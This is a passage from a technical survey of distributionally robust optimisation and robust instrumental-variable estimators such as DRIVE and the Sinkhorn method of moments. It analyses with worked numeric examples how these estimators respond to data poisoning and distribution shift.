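Standard adversarial training does not check for this. It moves each point separately up the loss to a local peak. In one dimension, with small enough steps, the moves never cross. In two dimensions they can, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues give an example with $\lambda=3$ and a loss with two peaks. Gradient ascent takes $(-1,1)$ to $(2.17,1.98)$ and $(1,-1)$ to $(-3.96,-2.00)$. The total squared distance is 36.6, and exchanging the destinations would reduce it to 28.0.

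The exchange raises the opponent's average objective from about 259 to 272. Sending both points to the second destination, where the loss is much higher, raises it to about 403. Cyclical monotonicity is therefore necessary for a good worst case but far from sufficient. Most of the shortfall here comes from a point that stopped at the wrong peak.

One of the two remedies, which addresses both faults, alternates gradient ascent with a step that reassigns each training point to the best destination found for any point in the batch. The other remedy represents $T$ as the gradient of a convex neural network, which makes $T$ cyclically monotone.

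Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared the methods on a regression problem with loss $\|(A_0+zA_1)\theta-b\|^2$, where $A_0$ and $A_1$ are fixed random $10\times10$ matrices, $b$ is a fixed random vector, and $z$ is an uncertain number. They trained the methods on ten values of $z$ between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, tested them on values drawn from ranges up to eleven times as wide, and averaged the results over ten runs. Under large shifts, all the DRO methods did much better than ordinary training. The convex-network method had the lowest loss, closely followed by the reassignment method, with separate ascent further behind. Sinkhorn DRO deteriorated fastest of the DRO methods, which the researchers attributed to bias in its gradient estimates.

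This result is not evidence for cyclical monotonicity, because $z$ is one-dimensional and separate ascent already satisfies the condition. The authors attribute the advantage of reassignment to points escaping weak local peaks. This explanation fits the loss, which is a convex quadratic in $z$ and so tends to peak at each end of the permitted range. A point climbing towards the lower peak can take over the better position found by another point.

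Their image experiments are higher-dimensional. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, accuracy under a strong suite of test-time attacks was 57.7% for the convex-network method, 54.5% for reassignment, 49.6% for Sinkhorn DRO and 48.9% for separate ascent. An ordinary classifier scored 0.2%. Wasted transport did not fully predict the ranking. Xu and Zhu's sampling method had about seven times the estimated waste of separate ascent, but its accuracy under attack was slightly higher, at 50.4%.

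All of these tests train on clean data and shift the test data. Solving the inner problem more accurately also matters for poisoning, because an upper bound on the clean loss is valid only if the computed worst case is not too low. But it cannot correct a radius that is too small, and it does not help with linear regression under the squared loss, where the exact worst case is known. With Euclidean length, that worst case is already cyclically monotone.

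### Learning the transport cost from the loss

Both approaches take the transport cost as given, although the earlier regression example showed that the fitted slope depends heavily on the price of moving a label relative to a feature. Ohnemus, Fochesato and colleagues (2025), in *Loss-aware distributionally robust optimization via trainable optimal transport ambiguity sets*, propose to choose the cost automatically. One of their options is

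$$c(\xi,\hat\xi)=\|L^\top(\xi-\hat\xi)\|^p,$$

where the matrix $L$ makes movement expensive in some directions and cheap in others. Among all such costs for which the ball contains the true distribution with probability at least $1-\delta$, they look for the one with the smallest worst-case loss. The resulting ball is narrow in directions that would raise the loss and can be wide in harmless ones.

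The algorithm's lower level solves the DRO problem for the current $L$, and its upper level adjusts $L$ using the derivative of that solution. Since the true distribution is unknown, Ohnemus and colleagues estimate the coverage probability by the bootstrap. They draw new datasets from the training records with replacement and count how often these lie within the radius of the original. The algorithm converges to a critical point, which need not be the best cost. They aim to make DRO less conservative about sampling error, and they test the algorithm on portfolio optimisation and linear regression.

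The bootstrap step fails if the records are poisoned, because every resampled dataset contains poison too. Suppose the earlier attack raises 5% of the labels by 20 in a dataset of 10,000 records. The share of poisoned records typically varies between resamples by about 0.2 percentage points, which corresponds to a transport cost of $0.002\times20=0.04$ if the cost of changing a label is the distance it moves. Removing the poison has a transport cost of $0.05\times20=1$. Other differences between resamples are also small at this sample size, so a ball that passes the coverage test can easily exclude the clean distribution.

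Searching for a small worst-case loss makes the ball more likely to exclude the clean distribution. A model fitted to poisoned data may do badly on clean data, in which case the algorithm can lower the worst-case loss by raising the transport cost of moving towards the clean distribution. Only a coverage test guards against this, and it has no access to the clean data. A modeller with a small trusted dataset could instead require the ball around the poisoned records to reach the trusted ones. The data would then determine the relative transport costs of moving labels and features, provided that the trusted sample is large enough for its own sampling error not to dominate the distance.

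## A Wasserstein ball around linear instrumental variable data

Two-stage least squares, the standard estimator for linear instrumental variable regression, ends in an ordinary least-squares fit, so DRO can be applied to its squared loss. Qu and Kwon (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Instrumental Variables Estimation*, put a $W_2$ ball around the data used in that fit and call the method DRIVE.

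### Two-stage least squares and the position of the ball

The first stage regresses the treatment $T$ on the instrument $Z$ and keeps the fitted values $\hat T$, the part of the treatment that the instrument predicts. The second stage regresses the outcome $Y$ on $\hat T$. A valid instrument is unrelated to the hidden confounder, so in large samples $\hat T$ is also unrelated to it, and the confounder no longer distorts the slope.

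In the gym example, if 100 people won the raffle and 100 lost, and we measure each variable as a deviation from its average, the fitted number of weekly visits is 1 for every winner and −1 for every loser. Regressing heart rate on these values gives a slope of −2, as before.

Replacing each outcome with its fitted value $\hat Y$ from a regression on the instrument does not change this slope. Every winner's heart rate becomes −2 and every loser's becomes 2, so the 200 records collapse onto two points. DRIVE makes this replacement and centres its ball on the fitted pairs $(\hat T_i,\hat Y_i)$. Qu and Kwon contrast this with an earlier method by Bertsimas, Imai and Li, whose ball is centred on the raw triples of treatment, outcome and instrument.

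Fitting averages over many records, so some poisoning becomes much easier to cover. Adding 50 to one winner's heart rate changes the raw data by about 3.5 in $W_2$. It raises every winner's fitted heart rate by 0.25 and lowers every loser's by 0.25, so the fitted data change by only 0.25. Adding 0.5 to every winner's heart rate has the same effect on the fitted data. With two groups of equal size, an attacker who moves a share $\beta$ of the outcomes by $\Delta$ changes the fitted data by at most $\beta\Delta$, compared with about $\sqrt\beta\,\Delta$ for the raw data. The reduction is smaller if the instrument takes many values and the attacker picks records where it is extreme, because those records influence the fit most. If the instruments are intact, though, changing treatments and outcomes by a root-mean-square amount $\rho$ never changes the fitted data by more than $\rho$.

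A corrupted instrument is different because it changes the fitting step. Suppose ten winners have average attendance and heart rates 10 below the winners' average, and ten losers have average attendance and heart rates 10 above the losers' average. An attacker swaps the two groups' recorded raffle results. No visit count or heart rate changes, but the estimated effect goes from −2 to +0.5. The fitted data move by about 2.4 in $W_2$, so a ball of that radius would still contain the clean fitted data. A modeller who knows only how far the visits and heart rates may have moved cannot know that the radius must be this large. Even that radius would not recover the clean estimate, since DRIVE with a radius of 2.4 returns about +0.35.

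Qu and Kwon consider other problems: instruments that affect the outcome directly, instruments that barely affect the treatment, and noise whose variance depends on the instrument. For each, they calculate a $W_2$ distance between the ideal and faulty distributions of treatment and outcome at a given value of the instrument. The average distance is proportional to the severity of the fault. For a direct effect of size $\eta$ and a standard normal instrument, it is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,|\eta|$.

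DRIVE uses a slightly different distance, because its ball surrounds fitted values, which keep only the averages at each value of the instrument. Uneven noise, the third fault, leaves these averages unchanged, so in large samples it has no effect on the distance.

### Why a fixed penalty need not cause bias

The closed form for $W_2$ and the squared loss applies directly to the fitted pairs. DRIVE therefore minimises

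$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(\hat Y_i-\theta^\top\hat T_i)^2}+\rho\sqrt{1+\|\theta\|^2}.$$

Qu and Kwon write $\sqrt\rho$ in the penalty because their $\rho$ bounds the squared distance. Ridge-penalised two-stage least squares has a similar objective without the square roots. Ridge shrinks the estimate at any positive penalty weight, so the estimate converges to the truth only if the weight falls to zero as the sample grows.

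DRIVE has no such requirement. Qu and Kwon prove that it converges to the true coefficients $\theta_0$ even if the radius tends to a positive limit, provided that this limit is at most

$$\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(\Gamma^\top\Sigma_Z\Gamma)} .$$

Here $\Gamma$ contains the true first-stage coefficients and $\Sigma_Z$ contains the second moments of the instruments. The expression is the smallest root-mean-square size of the fitted treatments over all directions, so stronger instruments allow a larger radius. The theorem also assumes that the instruments are valid and not collinear, that the noise has constant variance, and that slightly more than four moments are finite.

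With one treatment, the calculation is short. Let $s$ be the root-mean-square size of the fitted treatment. In a large clean sample the noise in the fitted outcomes averages out, and the objective becomes

$$s\,|\theta-\theta_0|+\rho\sqrt{1+\theta^2}.$$

The first term has a sharp corner at $\theta_0$. Moving away from it raises that term by $s$ per unit and lowers the penalty by $\rho|\theta|/\sqrt{1+\theta^2}$ per unit, which is always less than $\rho$. If $\rho\le s$, moving never lowers their sum, so the minimum stays exactly at $\theta_0$.

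In the gym example, $s=1$ and $\theta_0=-2$. At $\rho=0.5$, DRIVE gives −2 and ridge with weight $\rho^2$ gives −1.6. At $\rho=1$, DRIVE still gives −2 and ridge gives −1. The DRIVE estimate starts to shrink only when $\rho$ exceeds $s\sqrt{1+1/\theta_0^2}$, which is about 1.12 here. Qu and Kwon call this delayed shrinkage.

The corner exists only because $\hat Y$ contains no noise. If DRIVE used the raw outcomes instead, the first term would be $\sqrt{s^2(\theta-\theta_0)^2+\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the residual variance, and it would be flat at $\theta_0$. Any positive radius would then shrink the estimate, as it does in ordinary regression.

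### What delayed shrinkage does to a poisoned estimate

With one instrument and one treatment, the fitted pairs always lie exactly on a line, whether or not the data are clean. The slope of that line is the two-stage least-squares estimate, $\hat\theta_{\rm IV}$. The first term of the objective is therefore $s|\theta-\hat\theta_{\rm IV}|$ in every sample, with the same sharp corner, but at the estimate and not at the truth. For $\rho\le s$, DRIVE returns the ordinary estimate unchanged, including any error due to poisoning. For $\rho>s$, it returns the ordinary estimate truncated to the interval from $-c$ to $c$, where

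$$c=\frac{s}{\sqrt{\rho^2-s^2}} .$$

Adding 0.5 to every winner's heart rate changes the ordinary estimate from −2 to −1.75. DRIVE returns −1.75 until the radius is about 1.15, and larger radii move the estimate further from −2. If the attacker had subtracted 0.5, giving −2.25, a radius of 1.12 would restore the correct answer of −2, but the modeller would need to know that answer to choose the radius.

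The ball does give a useful upper bound on the slope error. In the regressions of earlier sections, a bound on the clean loss constrained the coefficients only weakly, because most of the loss could be noise. Here the clean fitted data have almost no noise in large samples, so their root-mean-square loss is $s|\theta-\theta_0|$. When $\rho\le s$ and the attacker altered only outcomes, the slope error is therefore at most $\rho\sqrt{1+\hat\theta_{\rm IV}^2}/s$. For the estimate of −1.75 and a radius of 0.25, the bound is 0.50 and the actual error is 0.25. The bound also applies to ordinary two-stage least squares, which gives the same estimate.

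Weak instruments also make the ceiling worse. In the earlier variant of the raffle, where winners go only 0.2 more times a week than losers, $s=0.1$ and the same tampering changes the ordinary estimate from −2 to +0.5. A radius of 0.25 covers the attack, but it exceeds $s$, and DRIVE truncates the estimate to the interval from −0.44 to 0.44. It returns +0.44 on the poisoned data and −0.44 on the clean data.

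When there are more instruments than treatments, the fitted points need not lie on a line. If the instruments imply different slopes, some misfit $m$ remains, measured as a root-mean-square residual. DRIVE with a small radius then shrinks the estimate towards zero by about $\rho m|\theta|/(s^2\sqrt{1+\theta^2})$, evaluated at the ordinary estimate. An attack that affects the instruments unequally therefore causes some shrinkage, but towards zero rather than towards the slope implied by the instruments that the attacker left alone. An attack that changes the slope equally through every instrument causes no shrinkage.

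### Two rules for the radius

Qu and Kwon propose two ways to choose $\rho$. The first estimates the limit in the consistency theorem from the first-stage regression and sets $\rho$ to a fraction of it. (An appendix uses the smallest singular value of the first-stage coefficients, but the theorem requires its square. In the weak raffle, with winning coded as 1 and losing as −1, the unsquared value allows a radius of 0.32 instead of 0.1.) They point out that the first rule does not respond to invalid instruments, because it does not use the outcome.

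Their second rule starts from an estimate such as two-stage least squares and computes the residuals $\hat Y_i-\theta^\top\hat T_i$. It resamples these residuals with replacement to obtain new errors $e_i$, and each time computes

$$\frac{\max_j\big|\frac1n\sum_i\hat T_{ij}e_i\big|}{\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i e_i^2}} .$$

The penalty is a scaled high quantile of this ratio, usually the 95th percentile. The procedure then refits the model and repeats until the penalty settles. In the simulations, the penalty settled quickly and was larger when the instruments were less valid. On clean data, the quantile tends to zero.

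With one instrument and one treatment, the residuals at the two-stage estimate are all zero and the ratio is undefined. Neither rule uses information about how many records an attacker may have altered or by how much.

### Invalid instruments and wages in other regions

The main simulation uses 500 repetitions, 2,000 records and a true effect of 1. Qu and Kwon vary how strongly the instruments directly affect the outcome and how strongly they are linked to the hidden confounder. The table gives mean squared errors for some of the settings. Anchor regression, one of the baselines, combines the objectives of ordinary and two-stage least squares.

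| Direct effect | Link to confounder | DRIVE | Two-stage | Two-stage with ridge | Ordinary least squares | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

DRIVE matches two-stage least squares when the instruments are valid and does much better when they are not. But the design may favour shrinkage. If the first-stage coefficients are positive, both faults push the estimate above 1, and the penalty pulls it back down. Qu and Kwon do not report the signs of these coefficients or the number of instruments, and they do not test negative direct effects. The comparison with ridge also depends on tuning. They used the resampling rule for DRIVE but chose the ridge penalty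 by cross-validation on prediction error, which does not reveal an invalid instrument.

The real-data study uses the economist David Card's records on schooling and wages in nine regions of the United States. Qu and Kwon trained each method on some regions and predicted wages in others with different average levels of schooling, using groups of a few hundred to about 2,100 people. DRIVE had the lowest mean squared error in five of nine comparisons and tied for the lowest in a sixth. Two-stage least squares was very unstable. In its worst comparison, its error was 3.18, compared with 0.364 for DRIVE and 0.328 for ordinary least squares. The study tests prediction under distribution shift, and a model can predict wages well without correctly estimating the causal effect of schooling.

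None of the experiments includes deliberate poisoning, such as replaced records, a tampered instrument or an attack optimised against the estimator. However, the simulations with a direct effect and no link to the confounder are equivalent to one simple attack. An attacker who adds 0.4 times the instrument to every outcome produces exactly the same data as a direct effect of 0.4. DRIVE's lower error in those rows is therefore evidence about one small, smooth corruption of the outcomes, in the direction the simulation uses.

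Kock and Preinerstorfer (2026), in *Robust Instrumental Variables*, study adversarial contamination directly and compare ordinary two-stage least squares with a robust version, W-2SLS. They find that even without contamination, the ordinary estimator can make large errors too often in finite samples, whereas large errors with W-2SLS are guaranteed to be about as rare as for a Gaussian average.

### Beyond the linear model

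An appendix by Qu and Kwon extends the penalty to general moment conditions. Let $\bar\psi(\theta)$ be the sample average of the moment functions and $W$ a positive definite matrix that weights them. The extended estimator minimises

$$\sqrt{\bar\psi(\theta)^\top W\,\bar\psi(\theta)}+\rho\sqrt{1+\|\theta\|^2}.$$

It is consistent for a fixed radius if, in the limit of infinite data, the first term is at least $\rho\|\theta-\theta_0\|$ for every permitted $\theta$. This condition reproduces the sharp corner of the linear case. But Qu and Kwon add the penalty by analogy rather than deriving it from a Wasserstein ball, so for a nonlinear model the radius no longer corresponds to a known amount of movement in the data. They report no experiments with it.

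A nonparametric version of DRIVE, in which the effect of the treatment could be any curve, appears not to exist yet. *A primer on optimal transport for causal inference with observational data* (Gunsilius, 2025) suggests it as a useful direction for future work. *Robustness Against Weak or Invalid Instruments* (Guo, Zheng and Bühlmann, 2026) takes a separate approach from DRIVE, using machine learning to exploit nonlinearity in the relation between instrument and treatment when instruments may be invalid.

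## The Sinkhorn method of moments and how it uses data geometry

DRIVE assumes that the treatment has a linear effect. For effects that may be nonlinear, *Geometry-Aware Instrumental Variable Regression* (Kremer and Schölkopf, 2024) proposes the Sinkhorn method of moments (SMM) and argues that it makes models less vulnerable to poisoned data. SMM uses the same entropy-smoothed transport distance as Sinkhorn DRO, but to find the smallest change to the data that would make a candidate model fit.

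### From conditional restrictions to the nearest distribution

SMM starts from the conditional moment restriction for curved effects, $\mathbb E[\psi(T,Y;f)\mid Z]=0$ with $\psi(T,Y;f)=Y-f(T)$. Checking this directly is hard when the instrument takes many values, because few records share any one of them. SMM therefore uses the equivalent form with instrument functions,

$$\mathbb E[\psi(T,Y;f)\,h(Z)]=0\quad\text{for every }h\in\mathcal H .$$

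To see why the two forms agree, suppose that the errors average more than zero whenever the instrument lies between 1 and 2. A function $h$ that is positive there and zero elsewhere reveals the violation by making the second expectation positive. *Functional Generalized Empirical Likelihood Estimation for Conditional Moment Restrictions* (2022), by Kremer and three colleagues, lets $h$ be any square-integrable function, which gives a continuum of conditions. A smaller class $\mathcal H$ can be enough, such as the smooth functions built from Gaussian bumps.

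A finite sample will hardly ever satisfy all of these conditions, even at the true curve. Empirical likelihood, which the statistician Art Owen introduced in 1988, copes with this by letting the data change a little. For each candidate $f$ it computes a profile,

$$R(f)=\min_P\ D(P,\hat P_n)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_P[\psi(T,Y;f)\,h(Z)]=0\ \text{ for every }h\in\mathcal H,$$

where $D$ measures how far $P$ is from the data, and it selects the $f$ with the smallest profile. In the traditional version, $D$ is a $\phi$-divergence and $P$ can only put new weights on the observed records.

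The choice of $D$ matters only when there are more conditions than unknowns. The gym example has two of each, so some line always satisfies both conditions without any change to the data. After the attack that raises the winners' average heart rate by 0.5, that line has a slope of −1.75, which empirical likelihood returns whichever distance it uses. When a curve with only a few coefficients must satisfy a continuum of conditions, the conditions conflict, and the distance determines which violations count most.

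### Three ways to change the data

If an attacker changes one person's record from 3 gym visits a week to 30, reweighting can give that record a weight near zero. Methods that add sampled points, such as the estimator Kremer and three co-authors proposed in 2023, move some probability from the observed records to new ones drawn from a model of the data. A method that uses a transport distance can move the 30 back to 3.

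Kremer and Schölkopf argue that reweighting is flexible enough for large clean samples, but may fail if small perturbations have corrupted the data, especially in complicated spaces such as images. This fits the earlier example, where all 100 labels had moved by 0.5 and reweighting had no uncorrupted records to favour. To Kremer and Schölkopf's knowledge, SMM is the first estimator for conditional moment restrictions that moves the data points.

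Minimising a distance that allows the true correction may still produce a different one. The other attack on the 100 labels raises a single label by 50 and the average by 0.5. Undoing it requires an average squared movement of 25, while lowering every label by 0.5 restores the same average with an average squared movement of 0.25. In the nearest distribution with the right mean, therefore, all 100 labels have moved slightly and the outlier remains. Because minimising squared transport cost favours many small repairs over one large one, it suits corruption made up of small moves better than gross errors.

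### The Wasserstein profile and the difference from DRO

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, had already combined empirical likelihood with optimal transport, for a different purpose. For linear regression their profile is

$$R_n(\theta)=\min_P\big\{W_2(P,\hat P_n)^2:\ \mathbb E_P[(Y-\theta^\top X)X]=0\big\},$$

the squared distance to the nearest distribution for which $\theta$ would be the best coefficient vector. They call $\theta$ plausible at radius $\rho$ if $R_n(\theta)\le\rho^2$. They then choose the smallest radius at which the true coefficients are plausible with probability $1-\alpha$, and run ordinary Wasserstein DRO with it. The DRO solution is itself a plausible vector at that radius.

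This radius is much smaller than the one in Farokhi's lemma, because the ball doesn't have to contain the clean distribution. It only has to contain some distribution with the same best coefficients. For a fixed number of features it typically shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, faster than Farokhi's sampling term. For the square-root lasso, which is DRO with feature movement measured by the largest change in any coordinate, Blanchet and colleagues derive

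$$\rho=\frac{\pi}{\pi-2}\,\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha/2d)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ gives the quantiles of the standard normal distribution and $d$ is the number of features. Ten features, 1,000 records and $\alpha=0.05$ give a radius of about 0.24.

The rule covers only sampling error, but the profile is also informative about poisoned data. In the 100-label example, the attack on one label moves the data a $W_2$ distance of about 5 from the clean data, but the clean average becomes plausible at a radius of 0.5. In general, if the poisoned data are within $\rho$ of the clean distribution, the true parameters are plausible at radius $\rho$. A modeller who knows such a bound could report the whole plausible set.

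SMM instead reports the single most plausible model. Side by side, the two problems are

$$\begin{aligned}\text{DRO:}\quad&\min_\theta\ \max_{P:\,W(P,\hat P_n)\le\rho}\ \mathbb E_P[\ell(\theta,\xi)],\\ \text{SMM:}\quad&\min_f\ \min_{P:\ \text{restrictions hold at }f}\ W_\varepsilon(P,\hat P_n).\end{aligned}$$

DRO maximises over distributions, whereas SMM minimises. SMM therefore has no radius and gives no ceiling on the clean loss. In the terms of the first section it belongs with robust statistics, since it assumes a favourable correction of the data, as trimmed regression does. (SMM does contain a maximisation, over the instrument function $h$, but that only enforces the restrictions and does not represent an attack on the data.)

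### Deriving the dual

Write record $i$ as $\xi_i=(t_i,y_i,z_i)$. Kremer and Schölkopf use the transport cost

$$c(\xi,\xi_i)=\tfrac12\big(\gamma_t\|t-t_i\|^2+\gamma_y\|y-y_i\|^2+\gamma_z\|z-z_i\|^2\big),$$

in which the weights $\gamma$ set the price of moving each kind of variable. Let $P_i$ be the distribution to which record $i$'s probability travels. As in Sinkhorn DRO, the transport cost and the entropy term together equal $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(P_i\|N_i)$ plus a constant. Here $N_i$ is a Gaussian jitter around the record, with variance $\varepsilon/\gamma_t$ in the treatment, $\varepsilon/\gamma_y$ in the outcome and $\varepsilon/\gamma_z$ in the instrument.

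To enforce the restrictions, add $\mathbb E_P[g(\xi)]$ to the distance, with $g(\xi)=\psi(t,y;f)\,h(z)$, and maximise over $h$. If $P$ violates any condition, a large enough multiple of the corresponding $h$ makes the sum as large as we like, so the minimisation over $P$ has to avoid it. For a given $h$, the problem splits into one for each record:

$$\min_{P_i}\big\{\varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(P_i\|N_i)+\mathbb E_{P_i}[g]\big\}=-\varepsilon\log\mathbb E_{N_i}\big[e^{-g(\xi)/\varepsilon}\big].$$

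This is the identity from Sinkhorn DRO with the sign of the loss reversed. Since $h$ may have any size, we can replace $h/\varepsilon$ by $h$ and then divide the whole objective by $\varepsilon$, which leaves

$$D(f,h)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n-\log\mathbb E_{N_i}\big[e^{-g(\xi)}\big].$$

The logarithm of an average would again make sampled gradients biased. Kremer and Schölkopf avoid sampling by using the fact that the jitter is narrow when $\varepsilon$ is small. Suppose for simplicity that only a one-dimensional treatment can move, and call its jitter $\delta$. To second order,

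$$g(t_i+\delta)\approx g+g'\delta+\tfrac12g''\delta^2,$$

with $g$ and its derivatives taken at the record. The jitter has mean zero and $\mathbb E[\delta^2]=\varepsilon/\gamma_t$, so expanding the exponential gives

$$\mathbb E_{N_i}[e^{-g}]\approx e^{-g}\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2\gamma_t}g''+\frac{\varepsilon}{2\gamma_t}(g')^2\Big),$$

and taking minus the logarithm,

$$-\log\mathbb E_{N_i}[e^{-g}]\approx g+\frac{\varepsilon}{2\gamma_t}g''-\frac{\varepsilon}{2\gamma_t}(g')^2 .$$

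If several variables can move, the middle term becomes $\frac\varepsilon2\Delta g$, where the Laplacian $\Delta$ is the sum of the second derivatives, each divided by its $\gamma$. The last term becomes $\frac\varepsilon2\|\nabla g\|_\Gamma^2$, the sum of the squared first derivatives, each also divided by its $\gamma$.

The gradient penalty comes from transport, and the Laplacian term comes from the smoothing. In the original scale of $h$, the gradient penalty is $(g')^2/(2\gamma_t)$, which does not depend on $\varepsilon$, and an unsmoothed Wasserstein distance would give the same term. Moving the treatment by $-g'/\gamma_t$ lowers $g$ by about $(g')^2/\gamma_t$ and adds a transport cost of half that amount, for a net decrease of $(g')^2/(2\gamma_t)$. The Laplacian term vanishes as $\varepsilon$ tends to zero.

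### The two-stage estimator and its kernel form

SMM first computes a preliminary estimate $\tilde f$ and uses it only in the gradient penalty. It then solves

$$\min_f\max_{h\in\mathcal H}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\big(1+\tfrac\varepsilon2\Delta\big)\psi(\xi_i;f)h(z_i)-\tfrac\varepsilon2\big\|\nabla\big(\psi(\xi_i;\tilde f)h(z_i)\big)\big\|_\Gamma^2\Big]-\frac\lambda2\|h\|_{\mathcal H}^2 .$$

The last term is added to the derived objective to keep $h$ smooth. The penalty uses a fixed $\tilde f$ because, if $f$ appeared there too, the minimisation could lower the objective by making the curve steeper, since treatments would then need to move less to repair any misfit. Fixing $\tilde f$ also makes the problem convex in the coefficients when $f$ is linear in them. The algorithm can repeat the procedure with the new estimate as $\tilde f$, and Kremer and Schölkopf found that it had effectively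 converged by the second round.

In the main version, the instruments cannot move ($\gamma_z=\infty$) and $\mathcal H$ consists of functions built from a kernel $k(z,z')$, which measures how similar two instrument values are. The gradient penalty then reduces to $\frac{\varepsilon}{2n}\sum_iw_i\,h(z_i)^2$ with

$$w_i=\frac{\tilde f'(t_i)^2}{\gamma_t}+\frac1{\gamma_y}$$

for a one-dimensional treatment. The best $h$ is a weighted sum of kernel functions centred at the observed instruments, so the maximisation has an exact solution. Let $L$ be the matrix with entries $k(z_i,z_j)$, let $\psi_\Delta$ list the values of $(1+\frac\varepsilon2\Delta)\psi(\xi_i;f)$, and put the $w_i$ on the diagonal of a matrix $W$. Then the profile is

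$$R(f)=\frac1{2n^2}\,\psi_\Delta^\top L\Big(Q+\frac\lambda\varepsilon L\Big)^{-1}L\,\psi_\Delta,\qquad Q=\frac1n\,LWL,$$

and only an ordinary minimisation over $f$ remains. The matrices have a row for every record, which limits the method to moderate samples. An alternative version represents $h$ by a neural network and keeps the minimax form.

The formula resembles that of the generalised method of moments, a standard econometric estimator that minimises a quadratic form in the average moments. Its optimally weighted version divides by the estimated covariance of the moments, so that noisy conditions count for less. Bennett and Kallus (2020), in *The Variational Method of Moments*, extend a minimax form of that estimator to infinitely many conditions. The kernel version of their estimator uses the squared residual $\psi(\xi_i;\tilde f)^2$ where SMM uses $w_i$, which measures the residual's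 sensitivity to movement of the data instead of its size. Bennett and Kallus prove that versions of their estimator are efficient on clean data, meaning that no regular estimator has a smaller variance in large samples. Estimates that use SMM's slope-based weights will generally be somewhat less precise on such data.

The smoothness penalty determines how much the weights matter. If $\lambda/\varepsilon$ is very large, $Q$ becomes negligible and the profile is proportional to $\psi_\Delta^\top L\psi_\Delta$, which does not contain the $w_i$. If $\lambda/\varepsilon$ is close to zero and every record has its own instrument value, $h$ can take any value at each record, and the profile becomes $\frac1{2n}\sum_i\psi_{\Delta,i}^2/w_i$. This is a weighted least-squares regression of the outcome on the treatment, which ignores the instrument and so is again biased by the hidden confounder. A useful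 value of $\lambda$ lies in between, where records with similar instruments have nearly the same value of $h$.

### Which records lose influence

Kremer and Schölkopf claim that SMM attaches less importance to points whose moment violation grows sharply when the data move slightly, and that this protects the model against poisoned data. The claim is easiest to test when only the treatment can move, as in their experiments, and the instrument takes a few separate values. Let group $g$ contain a share $p_g$ of the records, with average residual $\bar r_g$ and average weight $\bar w_g$. With a negligible $\lambda$, and leaving the Laplacian for later, maximising over $h$ separately in each group gives

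$$R(f)=\frac12\sum_g p_g\,\frac{\bar r_g^{\,2}}{\bar w_g}.$$

A group with a large $\bar w_g$ therefore has little influence. This agrees with the transport picture, since moving the treatments slightly is enough to remove a misfit where the curve is steep.

For a linear model $f(t)=a+\theta t$, the gradient is the same everywhere, so every record has the weight $\tilde\theta^2/\gamma_t$. The profile is then proportional to $\sum_gp_g\bar r_g^{\,2}$, which two-stage least squares also minimises, so SMM returns exactly the two-stage least-squares estimate and the geometry of the data has no effect. If the outcomes could also move, every weight would gain the same constant and the result would not change.

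For a curve, the weights can vary widely. Kremer and Schölkopf's main test problem uses $f(t)=3t^2-0.5t+0.5$, which gives $w=(6t-0.5)^2$ if $\gamma_t=1$. The weight is 0.25 at $t=0$ and 132.25 at $t=2$, so a misfit in a group at $t=0$ counts 529 times as much as an equal misfit in an equally large group at $t=2$.

Suppose the modeller knows everything about this curve except its intercept, whose true value is 0.5. Half the records have one instrument value and a treatment of 0, and the other half have another instrument value and a treatment of 2. Each group gives its own estimate of the intercept, and the estimator averages the two according to their influence. The table shows the results of three attacks in a large sample with the same noise in both groups. The SMM weights are computed from the recorded treatments.

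| Attack | Equal or residual-based weights | SMM weights |
|---|---|---|
| All treatments raised by 0.1 | −0.08 | 0.52 |
| Outcomes at $t=2$ raised by 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Outcomes at $t=0$ raised by 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

SMM does very well against small changes to the treatments, which are the threat that the transport cost describes. Raising a treatment from 2 to 2.1 changes the prediction by about 1.2, while raising one from 0 to 0.1 changes it by 0.02, so it makes sense to rely on the group at 0. But the weights depend on how steep the curve is, not on where the attack took place. Tampering with outcomes where the curve is flat causes twice the error it would with equal weights. On clean data, relying on one group also discards half the information and doubles the variance of the estimate.

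SMM cannot single out the bad records within a group. Since $h$ depends only on the instrument, records with the same instrument value receive the same $h$ and contribute equally to the group's average residual. If an attacker changes one treatment from 0 to 2 in a group of 100 records with treatments of 0, that record's residual at the true curve shifts by −11 and the group's average by −0.11. The average weight rises from 0.25 to 1.57, so the whole group, including its 99 clean records, loses about five sixths of its influence. With residual-based weights and a noise variance of 1, the average squared residual would rise from 1 to about 2.2, which would reduce the group's influence less.

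The reverse attack changes one treatment in the other group from 2 to 0. The residual shifts by 11, just as large an error, but the average SMM weight falls by 1%, which makes the group slightly more influential. The residual-based weight rises to 2.2, as before. SMM responds to a corrupted treatment only if the corruption moves the treatment to a steeper part of the curve.

If instruments could move too, the gradient penalty would contain another term, the squared residual times the squared slope of $h$, divided by $\gamma_z$. This term would discourage $h$ from changing quickly near records with large residuals. The kernel version omits it in exchange for an exact solution.

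All the weights also depend on the preliminary curve $\tilde f$. An attacker who distorts this curve can change which groups have influence, and repeating the procedure may not correct the distortion.

### The consistency theorem and a shifted intercept

Kremer and Schölkopf state that, on clean data, SMM converges to the true parameters, with an error of order $n^{-1/2}$ under an additional smoothness condition. The theorem assumes bounded data, a moment function that is smooth in the data, and a unique true parameter vector. The penalty $\lambda$ must tend to zero more slowly than $n^{-1/2}$, but the smoothing strength $\varepsilon$ does not shrink, because it is drawn once from an interval $[\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_2]$ with $\varepsilon_1>0$.

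For the quadratic model, this cannot be right. Write the candidate curve as $f(t)=at^2+bt+c$. Its second derivative is $2a$, so the Laplacian of the residual $y-f(t)$ in the treatment is $-2a/\gamma_t$, and the corrected residual in the objective is

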